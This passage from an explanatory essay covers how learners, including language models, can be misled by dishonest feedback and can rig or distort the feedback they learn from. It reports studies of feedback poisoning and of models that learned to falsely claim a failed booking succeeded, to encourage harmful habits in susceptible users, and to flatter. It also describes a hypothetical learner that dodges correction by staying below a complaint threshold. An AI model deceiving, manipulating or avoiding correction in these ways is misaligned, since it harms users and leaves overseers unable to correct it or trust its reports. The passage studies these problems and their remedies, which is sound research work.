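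This result was designed for faulty sensors, and Everitt and colleagues say that a supervisor's systematic errors probably need different assumptions. It applies to teachers only if the honest ones know the truth and agree on it, and if the sources are independent. For example, if a fungicide company pays three of the five neighbours, the majority will be wrong.

Teachers with competing interests may also keep one another honest. Wolitzky describes a listener who asks two advisers the same question and, if they disagree, does something that both dislike. Neither adviser can then gain by lying while the other tells the truth. For example, a farmer could threaten to buy from neither of two fungicide sellers if their advice differs. Wolitzky admits that such a threat isn't always realistic, and it doesn't stop the sellers from agreeing on the same lie.

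### How far one dishonest user can shift a model

When a company trains a language model on ratings from its users, a few dishonest ratings may do harm even if many others are honest. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth of which represented a dishonest user who could only write to the model and rate its answers. The test questions offered a choice between a true and a false statement about things the researchers had invented. The model favoured the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

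They then used false financial news and varied the amount of honest feedback:

| Honest feedback | False answers without dishonest feedback | False answers with 1,000 dishonest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 examples | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 examples | 32% | 73% |

Five times as much honest feedback made only a modest difference, but that feedback was about unrelated subjects, so none of it contradicted the false news. A majority of honest teachers can outweigh a dishonest one only on questions that the honest teachers also answer.

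The experiment doesn't show how easily one person could influence a commercial model. It used a model with seven billion parameters, and a single user would rarely supply a tenth of a large company's feedback, particularly if the company filtered it.

### What can take the place of sincerity

A learner that can't assume sincerity needs something else to rely on, and each alternative has limits:

| What the learner relies on | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
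|---|---|---|
| A model of the teacher's interests | The learner can work out which messages are credible, if the model is right | The detail that the teacher has no reason to reveal |
| Evidence the teacher doesn't control | Enough of it will expose a false claim that it bears on | That the learner will think of a factor nobody has mentioned |
| Several independent teachers | The true answer, if at most q lie and more than 2q answer the same question | Anything, if most of them lie or share an interest in the same lie |
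| Incentives for truth | Lying doesn't pay, if the incentives are large enough | That the teacher will mention everything relevant, or that the learner will still find the best policy |

Incentives for honesty usually depend on checking. If a lie earns the seller 10 and the farmer checks one claim in five, lying is unprofitable only if the penalty for being caught is more than 50. Such a penalty does not deter a seller who misleads the farmer with true statements. Other researchers have designed payments that reward honest feedback, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications.

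The farmer's own experiments wouldn't necessarily expose that seller either. Suppose the farmer sprays on the seller's advice but leaves one season in ten unsprayed as a test. With the earlier barley numbers, it eventually finds that unsprayed crops earn 42 on average and sprayed crops earn 45. The test would expose a seller who had invented the fungus. But if the seller has only kept quiet about temperature, the results show that spraying every year is better than never spraying, and the farmer has no reason to look further. A second neighbour who sells nothing could correct this by mentioning temperature once.

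## Can the learner distort the advice it learns from?

A learner can end up with the wrong goal even if its teachers are honest, because it acts while it is learning. Its actions affect which teachers it asks, what they see and when they give advice. If one answer would give the learner an easier goal than another, it may have a reason to seek that answer.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier career, so the child will get a reward of 10 if its goal is to be a banker and only 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". It can get the larger reward by asking its mother, but then it has chosen its goal instead of learning it.

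The problem comes from how such a learner values a policy π:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

Here h runs over the complete histories of what the learner might do and observe, and P(R | h) is the probability the learner assigns to the reward function R after h. The learner's actions affect both how much reward it earns and which reward function it uses to count that reward.

### Rigging and influencing

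A learning process is unriggable if the learner can't change, on average, the reward function it will end up with. From any point onwards, the expected reward function

Σₕ P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

must be the same for every policy. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, and the learner's history is merely evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

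where μ runs over the possible worlds. Whether the child's question meets these conditions depends on what it expects its parents to say:

| What the child expects | Goal if it asks its mother | Goal if it asks its father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
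| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the second case, the child can't improve its chances of becoming a banker. But if the parents disagree, its goal depends on which parent it asks, so no fact about the world determines what that goal is.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because nobody can change, on average, what the evidence about a fixed fact will show. An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues proved that it always has an uninfluenceable counterpart, which may include more possible worlds, with the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same best policy. The goals in that counterpart can be odd. In the second case above, if both parents would say "banker", the goal becomes 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

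An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its side loses. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program swaps the rewards.

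### A choice that is worse for every goal

A riggable process can also make the learner throw away reward. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1, whatever its goal turns out to be:

| The child asks | Reward if the goal is banker | Reward if the goal is doctor | Answer it will get | Reward it expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Its father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

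Asking the father is better by 1 for either goal. The child asks its mother anyway, because it compares the 9 with the 1.

Armstrong and colleagues proved that a learner with an unriggable process never makes such a choice if it follows its best policy. With any riggable process, at least one way of attaching different reward functions to the same answers would lead the learner to make such a choice, though other ways may not.

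They also simulated the child as a robot in a small grid, with money one step north (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope one step south (worth 1 to a doctor), the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move cost 0.1. Until the robot asked a parent, it counted each goal as half right. They defined the correct goal as whatever the mother would say, and compared the robot with one that pursued this goal whether or not it had asked her:

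| What the parents will say | What the ordinary robot learns to do | Reward by its own count | Reward by the correct goal | Reward of the other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks its father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

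In the first case, the robot asks a question whose answer it can already predict, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids a question for the same reason.

### Advice that follows mistakes

The barley learner has no reason to distort the advice it gets. It chooses each action using its current model, doesn't plan around how advice will change that model, and observes its real rewards. The danger arises when a learner can predict corrections and judges its success by whatever goal it ends up with.

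Suppose such a farmer thinks it is equally likely that only yield matters or that the village's goodwill matters too, and it changes its mind only when the neighbour corrects it. Pesticide gains 10 in the first case and loses 6 in the second, so the farmer expects to gain 2 on average each time it uses pesticide. Goodwill does matter, and the neighbour speaks when the average loss per season exceeds β = 4. If the farmer used pesticide every season, the neighbour would object and the farmer would have to stop. If it uses pesticide only every second season, the average loss is 3 and the neighbour stays silent. The farmer therefore still expects pesticide to bring a gain, and it keeps losing an average of 3 a season.

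The robot that asked nobody is a formal example of a learner avoiding correction. The same definitions apply to hiding errors and asking leading questions. If covering up a spoiled field prevents a correction, or if "You do want the highest yield, don't you?" gets a different answer from a neutral question, then the robot's goal depends on its own behaviour. The same is true if the owner forms preferences while answering. But Armstrong and colleagues did not model a teacher who watches for poor performance or whose answers depend on the wording. Their theorems describe a learner that plans perfectly, so it is conjecture that a real learner would discover these tricks.

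### Training on users' approval

A language model can learn such tricks without planning them. Training that reinforces whatever earns approval will also reinforce misleading answers that earn approval.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users, who acted as its teachers by rating its answers. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model on the best and worst ones. In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, and it learned to hide the error by telling them that the booking had succeeded.

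In another setting, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

Two obvious safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from hiding the booking error with false claims, but it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which avoided exposing the error. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go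 to New York in this weather.

The experiment shows that training can find these strategies when the feedback rewards them. The researchers set up the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real feedback does the same.

Real users have taught models milder tricks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then compared the versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each:

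| Weight on Love reactions in training | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned when users tend to approve rather than what they want. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes replying to a greeting with a goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

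OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for a similar reason. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined effect of this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was "slightly" off, but users in a small live test liked it, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April.

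The live test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users rated conversations more favourably than average when the model might have distorted their beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted or judged against their own values, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Users can't penalise an error they haven't noticed. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker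 answer.

### How much flattery comes from feedback?

A model has to produce flattering answers before feedback can reinforce them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculate how training then changes the probability of such answers. Training on a learned reward r multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k · r), then rescales the results to add up to one. The number k measures how strongly the training pursues reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers get a reward 1 higher than answers that correct the user. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time with k = 1, and 65% with k = 2. If the answers that correct the user got the reward 1 higher instead, agreement would fall to 8% with k = 1.

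To see which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to many questions that contained a user's mistake. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

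Recent studies suggest that models learn much of their flattery before they are trained on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Training on preferences increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models' scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it.

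Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish two behaviours in 13 versions of open models. Models trained only to predict text already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more weight if it came from a professor. They mostly kept their answer when the user simply objected, but every version with further training gave way more often. Conflicting accounts of where flattery comes from may therefore be about different behaviours.

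People's preferences also vary with how researchers collect them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people in three datasets preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. For mistaken moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to a public website that compares models, but −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. The researchers also found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points.

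These studies weaken the claim that human feedback is the main source of flattery. They don't contradict the experiment with simulated users, because they didn't test what happens when a model trains repeatedly on ratings from the people it talks to.

A learner can spoil its own feedback without flattering anyone. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small model shopped for simulated users and learned each night from the attempts that seemed, from the users' reactions, to have succeeded. Some users thanked it warmly for trying and left without buying anything. In three of five runs, it mistook one to three of these farewells for successes on the first night. Its performance in those runs collapsed, and at least 96% of what it learned came from failed attempts. In the other two runs, it did nearly as well as a learner that knew which attempts had succeeded.

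### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to define the goal as a fixed fact and treat advice only as evidence about it. A learner in an assistance game does this if its model of the teacher is correct. A child who bribed its mother to say "banker" would then learn nothing from her answer, so it would have no reason to bribe her.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. Suppose a learner must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. It could write an easy goal itself. If it must instead maximise what someone *would have written* if nobody had switched the learner on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the goal is whatever the learner would have learned by following it. In the grid example, the default was to go straight to the mother.

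The designer then has to settle in advance what counts as asking for advice and whose answers count. The learner may also find it hard to work out what a teacher would have said in circumstances that never arose. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process that people can modify while the learner is running is almost certainly riggable, so it is hard to combine a strict guarantee against rigging with a teacher's freedom to change the goal later.

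Another remedy is to finish learning the goal before acting on it, so that the learner can't steer its lessons towards a goal that is easier to pursue. But the barley farmer heard of fungus only because a crop had failed, and a farmer that had stopped learning would never add it to its goal. Separate stages also don't help if the goal is approval. Williams and colleagues collected ratings and trained their model in alternating rounds, and it still learned to mislead users.

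Teachers can also give feedback later, when they know more about the results. A traveller who waits until the airport to rate a booking assistant will know whether the ticket exists. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the wait by showing people plausible simulated outcomes before asking for their judgement. Their analysis indicates that this makes it harder for a model to gain approval by raising false expectations, even if the model simulates the outcomes itself. In their tests, models trained this way did consistently better on measures such as truthfulness than models trained on immediate feedback. Later feedback works less well when the harm stays hidden, as it did for Claude users who went on believing something false.

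The learner could instead get its feedback from someone it can't affect. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who didn't write the question would also reward agreement less, because they are less likely to share the questioner's mistake, but they haven't tested this. But an outside rater may know less about what the user wants, and can still miss subtle manipulation, as the model that filtered the booking conversations did. Automated judges can have their own bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges that emphasised values that seemed likely to favour flattery, such as supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 3.0 percentage points more often than when the judges played those values down.

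A more direct approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that a penalty of the right size prevents training from increasing such agreement while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at its original 20% but not reduce it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.
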